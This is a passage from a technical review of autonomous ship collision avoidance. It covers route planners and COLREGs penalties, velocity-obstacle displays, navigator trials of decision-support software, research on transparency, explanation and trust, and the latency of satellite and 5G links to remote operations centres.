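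The original planner then rates each route by its worst combination of ship and moment, including any penalty for breaking a rule. A route close to five fishing boats can therefore be rated no worse than a route equally close to one. A navigator would probably think the first route worse, since any of the five might move.

Because the planner checks every candidate, it always finds the one with the lowest penalty on its list, in a known number of steps. The list is coarse, but allowing one planned change of manoeuvre partway through would raise the number of combinations from 52 to 2,704. The planner only penalises collisions, so it still returns a manoeuvre when every candidate ends in one. A proposed manoeuvre may therefore be unsafe, and the operator needs to see the predicted passing distance with it.

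A planner that assumes other ships will go straight can propose manoeuvres that are too risky. In one crowded simulation, the planner found a path between crossing ships that was safe but left little room for error. When Johansen and colleagues added predictions in which the other ships' speeds were wrong by 1 metre per second and their directions by 3°, the planner instead stopped the ship to let the traffic pass. Stopping can also be risky. In another simulation, with a side wind, the planner rejected a stop when it allowed for drift and made two turns to starboard instead.

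### Choosing a manoeuvre for the ferry

The cargo ship is steering north at 12 knots, and the ferry is crossing from starboard at 10 knots. The table compares four possible manoeuvres, assuming that changes of course and speed take effect immediately. The delay is calculated for a ship that keeps to the manoeuvre until it is closest to the ferry, then returns to its route at the same angle or resumes its original speed.

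| Manoeuvre | CPA (nautical miles) | Which ship crosses ahead | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold course and speed | 0.26 | Ferry | None |
| Turn 30° to starboard | 1.72 | Ferry | 4 minutes |
| Turn 30° to port | 1.36 | Cargo ship | 7 minutes |
| Slow to 6 knots | 1.89 | Ferry | 12 minutes |

If the cargo ship holds its course, it will pass too close to the ferry. Turning to port leaves plenty of room but takes the cargo ship across the ferry's bow, which Rule 15 of the COLREGs requires a give-way ship to avoid if circumstances allow.

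A planner might still not count the port turn as a breach. In Johansen and colleagues' design, the rule penalty applies only when the other ship comes within a set distance. If an engineer sets that distance to one mile, passing 1.36 miles ahead of the ferry incurs no rule penalty, only the extra penalty for turning to port. In one of their simulations, the ship turned to port and passed ahead of several vessels crossing from starboard because they all stayed outside the set distance.

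Both remaining manoeuvres let the ferry pass ahead. Slowing down adds 0.17 miles of distance but takes eight minutes longer than turning, so the turn looks better if the ferry is the only concern. The assumption of immediate changes also makes slowing down look better than it is, since a loaded cargo ship loses speed gradually. But the turn leads towards the fishing boats, and an operator who would accept an eight-minute delay to keep clear of them should slow down. The planner will propose slowing down only if it has detected the boats and its settings give them enough weight.

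The safe distance matters just as much. On the planner's list, the smallest starboard turn that reduces the ferry's collision cost to zero depends on that setting:

| Safe distance setting | Smallest sufficient turn | Resulting CPA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mile | 15° | 1.01 miles |
| 1.5 miles | 30° | 1.72 miles |
| 2 miles | 45° | 2.38 miles |

The traffic is identical in each row. *Operationalizing COLREGs in SMART ship navigation* (Weber, Aylward and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis of AIS tracks in Norwegian waters, which found that ships began to manoeuvre on average 18 to 20 minutes before the closest point of approach and passed about 0.6 miles apart. A master used to such distances might find a 45° turn excessive, while one with a less manoeuvrable ship might want it.

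Johansen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the settings raises economic, ethical and legal questions as well as technical ones. Engineers answer many of these questions before the voyage, and the operator sees only the resulting line on a chart. An operator who rejects the line may disagree with the weight given to one factor, even if the calculation is correct. Recording the reason for each rejection, such as "too close to fishing boats", would help the owner review the settings.

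Officers may object to a proposal for reasons that the planner's cost function does not include. In a test of ways to explain proposals, Jose and colleagues asked four experienced officers to accept or decline the planner's manoeuvre in four simulated encounters. The officers accepted 12 of the 16 proposals. Three of the four rejections came in one encounter, with two ships approaching head-on, where the officers wanted to contact the other crews and choose a manoeuvre that would break a COLREGs rule. The planner considers only combinations of course and speed, so it cannot propose a radio call. The study was small and simulated a fast 8-metre boat, but the objection would apply equally to a cargo ship.

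### Showing which courses are unsafe

A velocity-obstacle display shows which manoeuvres to avoid. It plots every combination of course and speed as a point and shades the points that would bring the ship too close to another vessel. The idea is older than autonomous ships, and *Measuring Ship Collision Risk in a Dense Traffic Environment* cites a maritime version from 1983.

Suppose the operator wants to pass at least one mile from the ferry. At 12 knots, the shaded courses lie between about 24° to port and 15° to starboard. On the present course, the cargo ship would have to slow to just under 9 knots. The display also shows combinations that a short list might omit. A 10° turn to starboard at 12 knots gives a CPA of 0.76 miles, and slowing to 10 knots on the present course gives 0.71 miles, but doing both gives 1.14 miles.

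The operator may still have good reason to reject that combination, because the ferry's captain might not notice a 10° turn with a small loss of speed. An unshaded point is safe only if the other ship moves as predicted.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *A ship collision avoidance system for human-machine cooperation during collision avoidance*, chose a velocity-obstacle method after comparing how 14 representative algorithms could help an operator. An algorithm might produce one workable manoeuvre, the best manoeuvre, a list of manoeuvres, a whole region of safe manoeuvres, or all the unsafe regions. Only velocity-obstacle methods fully supported all five. Their design shows the unsafe region in red and marks the manoeuvre that the software rates best with an asterisk. The operator can choose any point outside the red region, and an alarm sounds if they choose one inside it.

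This leaves more of the choice to the operator than a single recommendation does. The operator also has to apply the COLREGs, because Huang and colleagues deliberately left the rules out of the automatic mode, arguing that interpreting them depends on experience. In their simulated crossing, the asterisk marked a turn to port for the give-way ship, and the operator was supposed to notice this and enter a turn to starboard instead. Once the starboard turn was entered, the software kept to it.

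If nobody intervenes, though, the ship carries out the manoeuvre marked by the asterisk. The operator can choose another from the display, but if they are called away to another ship, this one turns to port by default. Huang and colleagues accept that someone must watch the system continuously, which would remove much of the benefit of giving each operator several ships. In a centre that works this way, the default manoeuvre would have to follow the rules without an operator's intervention.

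The same design calculates how much room the ship has left to manoeuvre, and Huang and colleagues suggest that an operator could postpone the proposed action until no safe solution remained. This is poor advice for a give-way ship, which must act early, and it leaves no margin for error in the ferry's estimated course. The researchers tested the system only in simulation and did not measure how well navigators could read the display.

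### What navigators did with suggestions

Weber and colleagues at Chalmers University of Technology tested Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring (AIM), a product from the marine technology company Wärtsilä that suggests manoeuvres to officers on crewed ships. AIM shows a main suggestion and alternatives on a chart, and officers can play the situation forward to see where a manoeuvre would lead. On an autonomous ship, the software would carry out the main suggestion.

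The user's settings affect the advice. A longer time limit produces an earlier suggestion, often with a smaller turn, while a larger CPA limit usually produces a larger turn. If AIM cannot find a manoeuvre that meets the CPA limit, it lowers the limit and notifies the user. In the trial, the CPA limit was 0.5 miles and the time limit was 24 minutes. The ferry would fall within both, so AIM would already be suggesting a manoeuvre to the cargo ship's officer.

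Nineteen Swedish navigators, seven of them fourth-year students, took part in late 2020. Groups of three sailed three ships in the same simulated traffic, with AIM in some scenarios but not others. Before each run, they wrote down which ship they would act for, what they would do and what they expected the others to do.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Navigator and AIM acted for the same ship | 44 of 56 |
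| Navigator's plan was almost the same as AIM's main suggestion | 17 of 55 |
| Same kind of manoeuvre, but possibly later and larger | 23 of 55 |
| Navigator's forecast for another ship matched AIM's main suggestion for it | 56 of 110 |
| Navigator wrongly forecast what another navigator would do | 42 of 109 |

The navigators usually planned the same kind of manoeuvre that AIM proposed, but often at a different time. Some of this similarity may be because AIM influenced their plans. Weber and colleagues write that AIM was switched on after the navigators had written their plans, but also list it among the information available for those plans.

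The forecasts matter for traffic that mixes crewed and autonomous ships. If an autonomous ship had followed AIM's main suggestion, nearby crews would have expected its manoeuvre only about half the time. The crews were not very good at predicting one another's manoeuvres either, although the two measures are only roughly comparable.

One suggestion shows how misunderstandings could arise between software and crews. When two ships were meeting head-on, 12 miles apart, AIM suggested that one turn to port. This would have kept it away from land and other traffic, and Weber and colleagues accept that some would call it good seamanship, but only one navigator had considered it. If the other crew turned to starboard, as the rules require in a head-on meeting, both ships would move towards the same side.

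When a ship had to give way to one vessel and stand on for another, AIM ignored the duty to stand on. When a ship only had to stand on, some navigators could not see why AIM was suggesting anything. It was proposing to hold course for at least 15 minutes and then turn if no other vessel had acted, so a clearer label might have helped.

In 51 of 58 cases, with or without AIM, the navigators largely followed their original plans. This does not show whether AIM improved their decisions. In interviews, they treated AIM as an adviser and particularly valued being able to play the traffic forward. Those who disagreed with a suggestion early in a scenario tended to dismiss the system, while those who had first seen good suggestions were more forgiving. An operator's trust may therefore depend on which encounter comes first, even if the software's overall performance is the same.

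Decision support may help inexperienced people more than it helps these navigators. *Digital technologies can modify the decision making process on ship bridges* describes a simulator test in which both inexperienced people and experienced masters found safe routes through coastal traffic in fog while following the COLREGs. This is encouraging for centres that cannot recruit enough former officers, but it does not show that a novice would recognise a bad suggestion, which is the harder part of supervising a planner.

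### Language models for plans, hazards and radio

A planner that works with positions and speeds cannot act on the meaning of a diver's flag. *Foundation models on the bridge* tests whether a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, can do so. When a fast detector detects an unusual scene, the model examines the camera image and either picks one short, cautious path from a numbered set or tells the vessel to hold position. Other software has already checked that the paths lie in open water. The vessel carries out the choice while the operator prepares to take over, and the operator can override it immediately with a joystick.

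On 40 harbour scenes, models that answered in under ten seconds interpreted the scenes almost as well as slower ones. Their choices matched people's judgements more closely than simple geometric rules did, and kept the vessel further from fires. The whole sequence also worked in a trial on the water. However, the system relies on cameras alone, so it shares their weakness in darkness and fog.

Language models could also let operators plan in ordinary words. *Foundation models on the bridge* cites a 2025 study by Christensen and colleagues of mission planning by conversation, in which the operator kept the role of master. It also cites a 2024 simulator study in which Hodne and colleagues tested a conversational system for ship-to-ship radio. People trusted the system less than they trusted a human officer. The researchers argued for connecting it more closely to the ship's automation and keeping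 the remote operations centre in an oversight role. The connection to the automation is essential because if the system agrees by radio to pass behind a ferry, the planner must not then choose another manoeuvre.

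## Transparency, explanation and trust in the system's proposals

An operator who accepts the planner's proposed 30° turn for the ferry may have checked it and found it sound, or may have accepted it because the last twenty proposals were fine and this one looked similar. Designers hope that showing operators more of what the software is doing will encourage them to check, and several research groups have tested whether it does.

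Their results are easy to misread because the experiments measure different things under similar names.

| Term | Meaning | In the encounter with the ferry |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Showing what the system perceives, concludes and plans | The chart marks the ferry as the main risk and draws the planned turn |
| Explanation | Saying why the system chose this | "A port turn would cross the ferry's bow" |
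| Trust | An attitude: expecting the system to help when the outcome is uncertain | The operator expects the planner to handle crossings well |
| Compliance | Following the system's advice | The operator approves the turn |
| Reliance | Leaving a task to the system | The operator watches another ship because no alarm has sounded here |
| Calibration | Relying on the system when it is right and not when it is wrong | The operator approves the turn in open water but rejects it when it leads towards fishing boats |

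Jose and colleagues take the distinction between transparency and explanation from Endsley. Other researchers count reasons as part of transparency, so an experiment on "transparency" may also test explanation. The definition of trust comes from a 2004 paper by John Lee and Katrina See.

Aalberg, in *Increased autonomy of maritime transport*, uses two groundings to illustrate too much trust and too little. American investigators found that the officers of the *Royal Majesty* had relied too heavily on their bridge's automated features. When the *NCL Salten* ran aground near Trondheim in May 2025, its bridge watch alarm was off, according to police. Aalberg adds that nobody has established why it was off, so the case is a weaker example of too little trust.

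To measure whether operators' trust is calibrated, researchers need to know which proposals the operators rejected, because an overall compliance rate gives little information. Suppose a system that recommends turning left or right is correct in seven encounters out of eight. An operator who always obeyed it would turn the correct way 87.5 percent of the time. One who obeyed it in seven encounters out of eight, chosen at random, would turn the correct way only about 78 percent of the time, even though this operator's compliance rate would match the system's accuracy.

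### The argument for transparency

Supporters of transparency argue that showing operators what the system perceives and plans raises their situation awareness. They expect this awareness to help operators judge proposals better, and so intervene when they should and not otherwise.

Research on other autonomous systems offers some support for transparency. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018), in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency And Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, reviewed their work on robots and planning software and concluded that a display model based on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness helps people share an understanding with the software and calibrate their trust. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found transparency promising for automation in the components of a complex system,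 but warned developers not to assume that it works for software that acts more like an agent. A collision avoidance planner is closer to this agent-like software.

The argument can also fail at any step. For example, an operator may fully understand that the ship will turn behind the ferry but not consider whether it should.

### Whether operators understand more

The best maritime evidence for the first step comes from van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance*. They asked 34 navigators to interpret what an autonomous collision avoidance system was doing in 16 traffic situations. The display had four levels of transparency, and the traffic had two levels of complexity.

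The team had described the display's design a year earlier, in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*. It adds information in layers, starting with the decision and working back to the data:

1. **Decision.** The radar screen shows the ship's planned track for the next 18 minutes, its current and next actions, and whether it intends to give way.
2. **Analysis.** The most dangerous ship appears in red, and any other ship that affected the plan appears in orange. Labels give the type of encounter, and a ring around the ship shows where it has room to manoeuvre.
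3. **Input data.** Every object the system has identified gets a green circle and a type, and a table lists the state of the sensors.

The designers put the decision first because a supervisor initially wants to know whether the system can avoid the collision. But in the crossing with the ferry, the decision layer alone would show a sensible turn and nothing about the fishing boats. With the analysis layer, an operator could notice that the fishing boats are not orange, which would mean the planner has not taken them into account. With the input layer, a radar echo without a green circle would mean the software has not identified that object. In both cases the clue is a missing marking, which people are generally worse at noticing than a red symbol.

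More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without increasing their mental workload. Complex traffic reduced awareness overall, but transparency cancelled that effect for comprehension, the second of Endsley's levels. The team defined complex situations as those in which obstacles prevented certain manoeuvres, as the fishing boats do here. The result is useful because operators most need to understand the plan in those situations.

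Navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when the display also showed its reasoning. An operator with 19 minutes before the ferry's closest approach has time for this, but one who has just taken over another ship's emergency may not.

The team also kept the situations simple by having the ship in conflict with only one vessel at a time and leaving out bad weather and technical faults. The navigators' task was to interpret the system, so the experiment supports only the first of the argument's three steps. Van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, draws on the same 34 navigators, so it is not a second test.

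*Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2024) reports a simulator study in which nautical students and licensed navigators used layers of labels, diagrams and simulations. The researchers measured situation awareness with SAGAT, which questions people about the traffic partway through a run. Participants preferred the layers that showed what would happen next, but the layers did not raise awareness uniformly across its three levels, and some participants tended to become passive in their decisions.

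Madsen (2024), in *Human Centred Design in Autonomous Collision Avoidance*, sounds more confident and credits the layers with better performance and better awareness of the future. The two accounts may be compatible. An on-screen simulation projects the situation for the navigator, who can then describe the next ten minutes correctly without having worked them out. It also gives the navigator less reason to act. Passivity is harmless when the plan is good, and even desirable if it prevents a needless takeover. The finding is therefore worrying only to the extent that navigators also stay passive when the plan is bad.

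### Whether they make better choices

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, measured what people did with advice that was sometimes wrong. Psychology undergraduates working online each steered a ship past one other ship in 40 short encounters. Sixteen seconds into each encounter, an aid called Caskade recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course. The student then had eight seconds to pause the encounter and choose, and afterwards saw a score for passing distance, efficiency and following the rules. The students knew that Caskade could be wrong but not how often.

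In the first experiment, with 72 students, Caskade gave the wrong advice in 4 of the 32 encounters that called for a turn. The transparency consisted of telling students beforehand that Caskade took the collision rules into account. Students followed its turn advice almost as often when it was wrong (68 percent) as when it was right (72 percent).

Pharmer and colleagues nevertheless count this form of transparency as a success, because students followed correct advice to turn left, against the usual rule, more often than in an earlier experiment without the instruction. They report a rise from 48 to 61 percent, but elsewhere in the paper they give the earlier experiment's figure as 63 percent, which would mean there was no rise. Given this discrepancy, and because the aid's algorithm changed along with the instructions, I would not base a training programme on the comparison.

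The second experiment is better because it had its own control group. Half of the 56 students saw Caskade's confidence in each recommendation, shown as a percentage. This time the advice was wrong in 8 of the 32 turning encounters. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2022) had already published a short version of this experiment in *When Transparency Fails*, so the two papers are not separate evidence.

| | With confidence figure | Without |
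|---|---|---|
| Followed correct turn advice | 76.2% | 74.5% |
| Followed wrong turn advice | 60.6% | 51.3% |
| Trust in the aid, out of 10 | 7.2 | 8.1 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The figure did not help students catch the aid's mistakes, and if anything they caught fewer.

One reason may be that the percentages were not very informative. The next table combines both groups.

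| Difficulty of the encounter | Advice actually correct | Confidence shown | Advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100% | 75–80% | 81% |
| Moderate | 73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| Hard | 59% | 65–69% | 64% |

The aid's accuracy varied by 41 percentage points, but its stated confidence varied by at most 15. A student who saw 78 percent confidence could not have known that the aid was never wrong at that level. Students who were not shown the confidence figure also followed the advice less in hard encounters, probably because they had learned from their scores when it failed. The experiment therefore shows that a confidence figure with such a narrow range adds little when students get feedback after every encounter. Operators at sea rarely get such prompt feedback, so an accurate figure might help them more.

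Human judgement did not improve the results either. In the second experiment, students made the choice that Caskade's designers considered best in at most about 67 percent of the turning encounters, whereas always accepting the system's proposal would have given them 75 percent. Trained navigators would presumably do better, but any supervisor who can't tell good proposals from bad ones makes the combined system worse by intervening.

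When the advice was wrong, students who followed it passed the other ship at average distances of 56 to 58 pixels, while those who rejected it passed at only 21. Advice counted as wrong if its combined total for safety, efficiency and rules was worse, so it could still be the safer choice. Still, such a large gap makes it hard to treat every rejection of wrong advice as a success.

Trust predicted behaviour only moderately. The correlation between students' trust ratings and compliance was 0.45 in the first experiment, and 0.59 and 0.67 in the two groups of the second. Squaring these correlations shows that trust was associated with about 20 to 45 percent of the variation in compliance. Trust questionnaires are therefore a poor substitute for observing how operators use a system.

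Pharmer and colleagues suggest that comparing the passing distances of different manoeuvres might help people more than a confidence figure would. Jose and colleagues have built a display that makes this comparison.

### Explaining a turn by comparing it with another

Someone who asks why a ship is turning to starboard usually has an alternative in mind, such as turning to port or slowing down. A contrastive explanation answers by comparing the two. Jose and colleagues generate one from the planner's own cost terms:

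1. The planner chooses the manoeuvre with the lowest total cost.
2. The software selects something to compare it with. One comparison is the original route. Another is the cheapest candidate of a particular kind, such as a port turn.
3. It subtracts the costs term by term and keeps only the terms on which the chosen manoeuvre does better.
4. It takes the term with the largest gain and converts it into something a navigator would recognise, such as a passing distance or the number of a COLREGs rule.
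5. It puts the result into a ready-made sentence.

In symbols, the explanation uses the cost term *f* for which *f*(alternative) − *f*(chosen) is largest.

Suppose the planner proposes a 30° turn to starboard to avoid the ferry, and the operator wants to compare it with a turn to port. The lowest-cost port turn is also 30°. The starboard turn passes the ferry at 1.72 miles and the port turn at 1.36 miles. The safe distance is set to 1.5 miles, and the planner penalises rule-breaking within 2 miles. The costs below are invented for illustration.

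| Cost term | 30° to starboard | 30° to port | Gain from starboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| COLREGs | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Planned course | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Previous course choice | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Other three terms | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 22 | 17 |

The proposal's largest gain over a port turn is in COLREGs compliance, so the displayed explanation would be that a port turn breaks Rule 15 by crossing ahead of the ferry. Compared with the original route, the largest gain would almost certainly be in collision risk, and the explanation would be that the ships pass 1.72 miles apart instead of 0.26.

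These sentences are short and easy to check, but they depend on the planner's settings. If an engineer has set the rule penalty to apply only within one mile, the port turn no longer incurs it. The largest gain then comes from collision risk, and the display shows that the ships will pass 1.72 miles apart instead of 1.36. An operator could reasonably conclude that port is nearly as good, because the explanation omits that a port turn would take the ship across the ferry's bow. If the safe distance is also one mile, the only gain left comes from the planner's small extra penalty for port turns. The sentence for that term compares the sizes of the two course changes, which are both 30°.

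Step 3 has a more serious weakness. The method discards every term on which the chosen manoeuvre does worse, so the operator sees only reasons in favour of the planner's choice. Suppose the planner has detected the fishing boats, and they make collision risk higher on the starboard turn than on the port turn. If the starboard turn still has the lower total, the display will cite Rule 15 and omit the collision risk, which is the fact most likely to make the operator prefer slowing down. Showing the largest loss beside the largest gain would fix this and add only one line of text, though it would still not reveal a boat that the sensors missed.

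### What four officers made of the explanations

The four officers who judged the planner's proposals for Jose and colleagues saw this display. They watched the encounters on video and could pause and rewind before deciding. They then rated the explanations from 0 to 10 and discussed them.

The officers generally found the explanations useful for understanding the planner and liked having an alternative to compare. They were less sure that the display gave them enough information to make a decision, perhaps partly because it lacked a camera view and some of the usual chart and radar tools.

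The officers' answers about reacting quickly suggested that the explanations added to their workload. One officer had largely ignored the text in the first encounter because the drawn track was clear enough. Another expected explanations to save time when several ships were involved. An added workload would fit the longer comprehension times that van de Merwe and colleagues measured, but the evidence for it is much weaker, because the officers only gave opinions about speed and nobody timed them or measured their workload.

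Three of the four wanted to choose the alternative themselves. One thought that offering a lower speed was unnecessary because officers rarely slow down to avoid a collision. But in the crossing with the ferry, a lower speed is the alternative the operator most needs to see. This is one reason to let software suggest a comparison, even if the operator can change it.

Every participant saw the explanations, so the study cannot show whether the explanations changed any decision. Jose and colleagues also warn that people tend to like new things. One officer thought explanations would matter more on a large ship than on the simulated small boat, because bad choices take longer to correct on a large ship.

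### How trust changes during an encounter

*Experimental trust dynamics modelling in supervised autonomous ship navigation in collision avoidance scenarios* (Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025) describes a Delft University of Technology study of trust in an encounter much like the one with the ferry. In a full bridge simulator, 26 seafarers watched a 225-metre bulk carrier meet a container ship approaching from starboard. They believed the carrier was autonomous, but an experienced ship handler, hidden from them, was steering it according to a script.

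The carrier always avoided the collision, turning to starboard at the normal time, to port at the normal time, to starboard very early, or to starboard at the last moment. After each run, the seafarers rated their trust in the ship at each of five stages, on a scale from 1 to 7.

Trust stayed steady while the ship followed its route, fell when it began to decide and manoeuvre, and partly recovered afterwards. The changes were small, with average ratings between 3.62 and 3.94. Participants trusted the ship significantly more when it turned to starboard at the normal time than when it turned to port. Song and colleagues also report that turning very early or at the last moment lowered trust.

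People with less than five years at sea gave consistently high ratings, while those with more than eight gave lower ratings at the start, which then fell slightly. The first group had only about five people, so this is weak evidence at most. Everyone rated all five stages after the run had ended, so they already knew the ship had escaped when they rated how they had felt beforehand.

The participants could not intervene, and the experiment measured only their attitudes. Still, the preference for starboard matches the behavior of Caskade's users, who in the first experiment followed correct advice to turn right 82 percent of the time and correct advice to turn left 61 percent of the time. Norwegian ferry crews interviewed by Aalberg similarly judged automation by whether it did what they would do.

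Judging a proposal by whether it looks familiar is sensible when the crew know the waters and the rule fits the situation. But it also makes it easy to accept a mistake that looks familiar. For example, a starboard turn towards fishing boats may obey the COLREGs, come at the normal time and look like good seamanship, so an operator who judges by appearance would probably trust it more than a slower, safer alternative.

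### Why Norwegian officers distrust autonomous ships

Experience with automation can build considerable trust in it. In the survey reported by Aalberg, 2,016 bridge officers on Norwegian ships scored an average of 4.08 out of 5 for trust in the automation they already had. A larger group of nearly 7,000 seafarers averaged only 2.19 when asked whether more automation and self-driving vessels would make shipping safer. The gap is a rough measure because the groups and questions differ, but it is too large to ignore.

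Aalberg and Kongsvik sorted written comments from 1,009 of the officers into 12 topics for a 2026 article in the *WMU Journal of Maritime Affairs*. The table lists some of the reasons, with quotations from Norwegian SciTech News and an assessment of whether a more transparent display would address them.

| Concern | An officer's comment | Would more transparency help? |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | "Whatever technology is introduced must be virtually flawless." | It could reveal some faults but would not prevent them |
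| Emergencies | "How will the ship handle a total power outage?" | Very little |
| Work done by the crew | "Who will evacuate passengers?" | No |
| Loss of skill | Crews will be less engaged and know less about navigation | Not by itself, and passive supervision could make it worse |
| Rough weather | Autonomous ships may not take the "bad weather route" that crews use | It would show the planned route, but someone would have to change it |
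| Ease of use | Systems should be easy to operate manually | Only if the display stays simple |
| Gradual introduction | Ships should sail for a long time with people aboard first | No, though it might make the trial period more informative |

Most of these officers doubt that the equipment will work, or that anybody will be there when it doesn't. They are not asking for an explanation of the software's reasoning. A company that responded with a better display might raise their trust without giving them better reason for it, which would make that trust less well calibrated.

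The comments come from officers who chose to write something, and most had no autonomous ship to base their views on. Professional pride also affects trust. Aalberg's thesis, *Safety Implications of Maritime Bridge Officers' Trust in Automated and Autonomous Technology* (2026), found that the officers most committed to their profession were especially mistrustful of future autonomous vessels. Aalberg suggests they may fear that seamanship will count for less. The survey did not ask about job security, but Aalberg saw little sign that the ferry crews worried about it.

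Those crews show that people can distrust automation in principle and still rely on it too much. Aalberg spent nine days aboard automated car ferries whose software follows a fixed route but does not avoid other ships. Crews came to trust it through use, sometimes too much. The system sounds an alarm near the dock so that someone will take over, and stops the ferry if nobody does. In fog, some crews deliberately ignored the alarm and let the ferry stop, which gave them time to look around before docking. This broke the safety procedure, which required them to take control at any alarm.

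It may also have been good seamanship. The crew understood what the software would do and used it to reduce their workload. But this worked only while their understanding was right, and a software update that changed the stopping behaviour could have surprised them.

### Adapting the display to the operator

If reasons help in complex traffic but slow people down in simple traffic, a display should perhaps vary how much it shows. Zhang and colleagues propose adaptive transparency, in which software estimates the operator's state and uses it to decide what to explain and when. This is meant to avoid overload and help operators take over in time. The software could estimate the operator's state from, for example, behaviour, electrical activity in the brain (EEG) and blood oxygen in the brain, which a headband can measure with light.

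In the ferry crossing, the system might show only the planned track to an operator who had been watching the ship all along. For an operator who had just switched from monitoring another ship, it might first show the ferry's position and the ship's duty to give way, then the reason for the turn.

This is still a proposal, and it could go wrong in at least two ways. First, an operator who hasn't noticed the fishing boats will show no sign of strain, so the display may offer them less help when they need it most. Second, if the display shows reasons only some of the time, an operator can't tell whether a missing warning means there is no danger or that the software withheld it because they seemed too busy. Warnings that could change the decision should therefore stay on the screen whatever the operator's state.

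Jose and colleagues suggest letting operators ask for explanations, which is simpler and needs no headband. But people who wrongly believe they understand won't ask. A compromise would be to show an explanation automatically when the traffic is complex, which the software can judge far more easily than a person's state of mind.

A fair test would compare all of these with a display that always shows the minimum and one that always shows everything. It would also need a group that sees explanations as often as in the adaptive version but at random times, because any benefit might otherwise come simply from showing less. The participants should be trained operators who can take control, and some proposals must be wrong, including some that follow the rules and look ordinary. The main measures would be how many bad proposals operators stopped, how many good ones they rejected, and how much time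 remained when they acted.

Such an experiment would have to be large. If van de Merwe and colleagues repeated theirs with one proposal in eight wrong, 34 navigators judging 16 situations each would face a total of 68 wrong proposals, or 17 for each of the four displays. If navigators stopped 9 of 17 with one display and 12 of 17 with another, the difference could easily be due to chance. Making more of the proposals wrong would give clearer results, but it would also teach participants to be suspicious, which operators of a reliable system have little reason to be.

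## Real-time computing and the ship-to-shore link

A proposed turn is useful only if it reaches the operator in time for them to act on it. Engineers call a system real-time if it must deliver each result before a deadline set by the situation. A late result counts as a failure, even if it is correct.

How quickly the system must respond depends on the task. The ferry is 19 minutes from its closest point of approach, so a planner that takes five seconds to propose a turn is easily fast enough. Someone docking the same ship by camera needs a new picture several times a second, and a five-second delay would make the job almost impossible.

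### Fast links and dependable links

A connection can be fast on average and still miss its deadlines. *FjordLink* (Denizer, Dohse and Landsiedel, 2025) reports four months of connection measurements from a research vessel on the Kiel Fjord in Germany. It compares Starlink, a low-orbit satellite network, with two 5G mobile networks, one of which still relied partly on 4G equipment. The table gives the round-trip time, the total time for a message and its reply, measured while the vessel was moving.

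| Network | Median | Slowest 10 percent took at least | Slowest 1 percent took at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink | 46 ms | 56 ms | 82 ms |
| 5G only | 41 ms | 156 ms | 1,376 ms |
| 5G with some 4G | 38 ms | 55 ms | 450 ms |

If a reply had to arrive within 100 milliseconds, Starlink would meet the deadline more than 99 percent of the time. The 5G-only network has a lower median delay but would miss the deadline more than 10 percent of the time. Its longest delays probably occurred at the edge of its coverage, because in port 99 percent of replies arrived within 118 milliseconds.

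Older satellite services are slower because their satellites are much further away. *Maritime Communications*, a 2022 survey, puts the delay through a geostationary satellite at at least 240 milliseconds. A command and the picture showing its effect must each make that trip, so distance alone adds about half a second.

The link needs upload capacity as well as speed because the ship sends video to shore, but public mobile networks give most of their capacity to downloads. *Considerations on data capacity in 5G networks for MASS vessel communication* (2025) concludes that public 5G lacks the upload capacity for remote control outside the usual coverage areas. Denizer and colleagues got better results on the fjord, where they tried to send 50 megabits per second and averaged 41 to 49 over 5G and 36 over Starlink. The two findings are compatible because their vessel stayed fairly close to a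 city.

*Exploring the Dynamics of Data Transmission in 5G Networks* (Smirnov and Tomforde, 2024) simulated the same vessel docking at Kiel. It estimated that 50 megabits per second would carry six to eight good-quality camera feeds and one lidar. When the network had room for this data, round trips took 20 to 50 milliseconds. When other users took up capacity, data queued and round trips rose to one second where coverage was good and two where it was poor. The simulation relied on guesses about the mobile company's equipment, but video also stalled on real voyages. An operator who asks for every camera at once may therefore delay all the feeds, unless the software lowers the picture quality before a queue forms.

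Harbours add their own obstacles. *Advancing Remote Control Capabilities for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Bokern, Piotrowski and Steidel, 2025) reports average delays measured between a test vessel in Emden harbour and a remote operations centre.

| | 5G | 4G |
|---|---|---|
| Control request | 277–283 ms | 625 ms |
| Reply | 51–56 ms | 54 ms |
| Video | 63–86 ms | 85–131 ms |
| Video data lost | 3–5% | 15–24% |

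All these averages fall within the limits that Bokern and colleagues take from Bureau Veritas, a company that certifies ships: one second for control and 2.5 seconds for video. The 4G link's main problem, which these delay limits don't measure, was losing up to a quarter of the video data. When a second control desk joined, the 4G connection failed altogether. Signals were weakest near dry docks and cranes. The certifiers' guidelines recommend sending commands ahead of video, which the test system did not yet do, so a better design might have kept the connection usable.

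### Adding up the delays

If the ferry turns unexpectedly, the cargo ship's software has to detect the turn and revise its proposal. The operator then has to receive the proposal with a current camera picture, and the approval has to travel back to the ship. The sum below excludes the operator's thinking time.

| Stage | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing: one radar sweep | 2.5 s | Assumed |
| Fusion: four more sweeps to confirm the turn | 10 s | Assumed |
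| Planning: wait for the next run | Up to 5 s | Interval in Johansen and colleagues' planner |
| Capturing and encoding video | 0.1 s | Assumed |
| Transmission to shore | 0.07 s | Average for video over 5G in Emden |
| Decoding and display | 0.1 s | Assumed |
| Command's way back | 0.28 s | Control requests over 5G in Emden |
| Total | About 18 s | |

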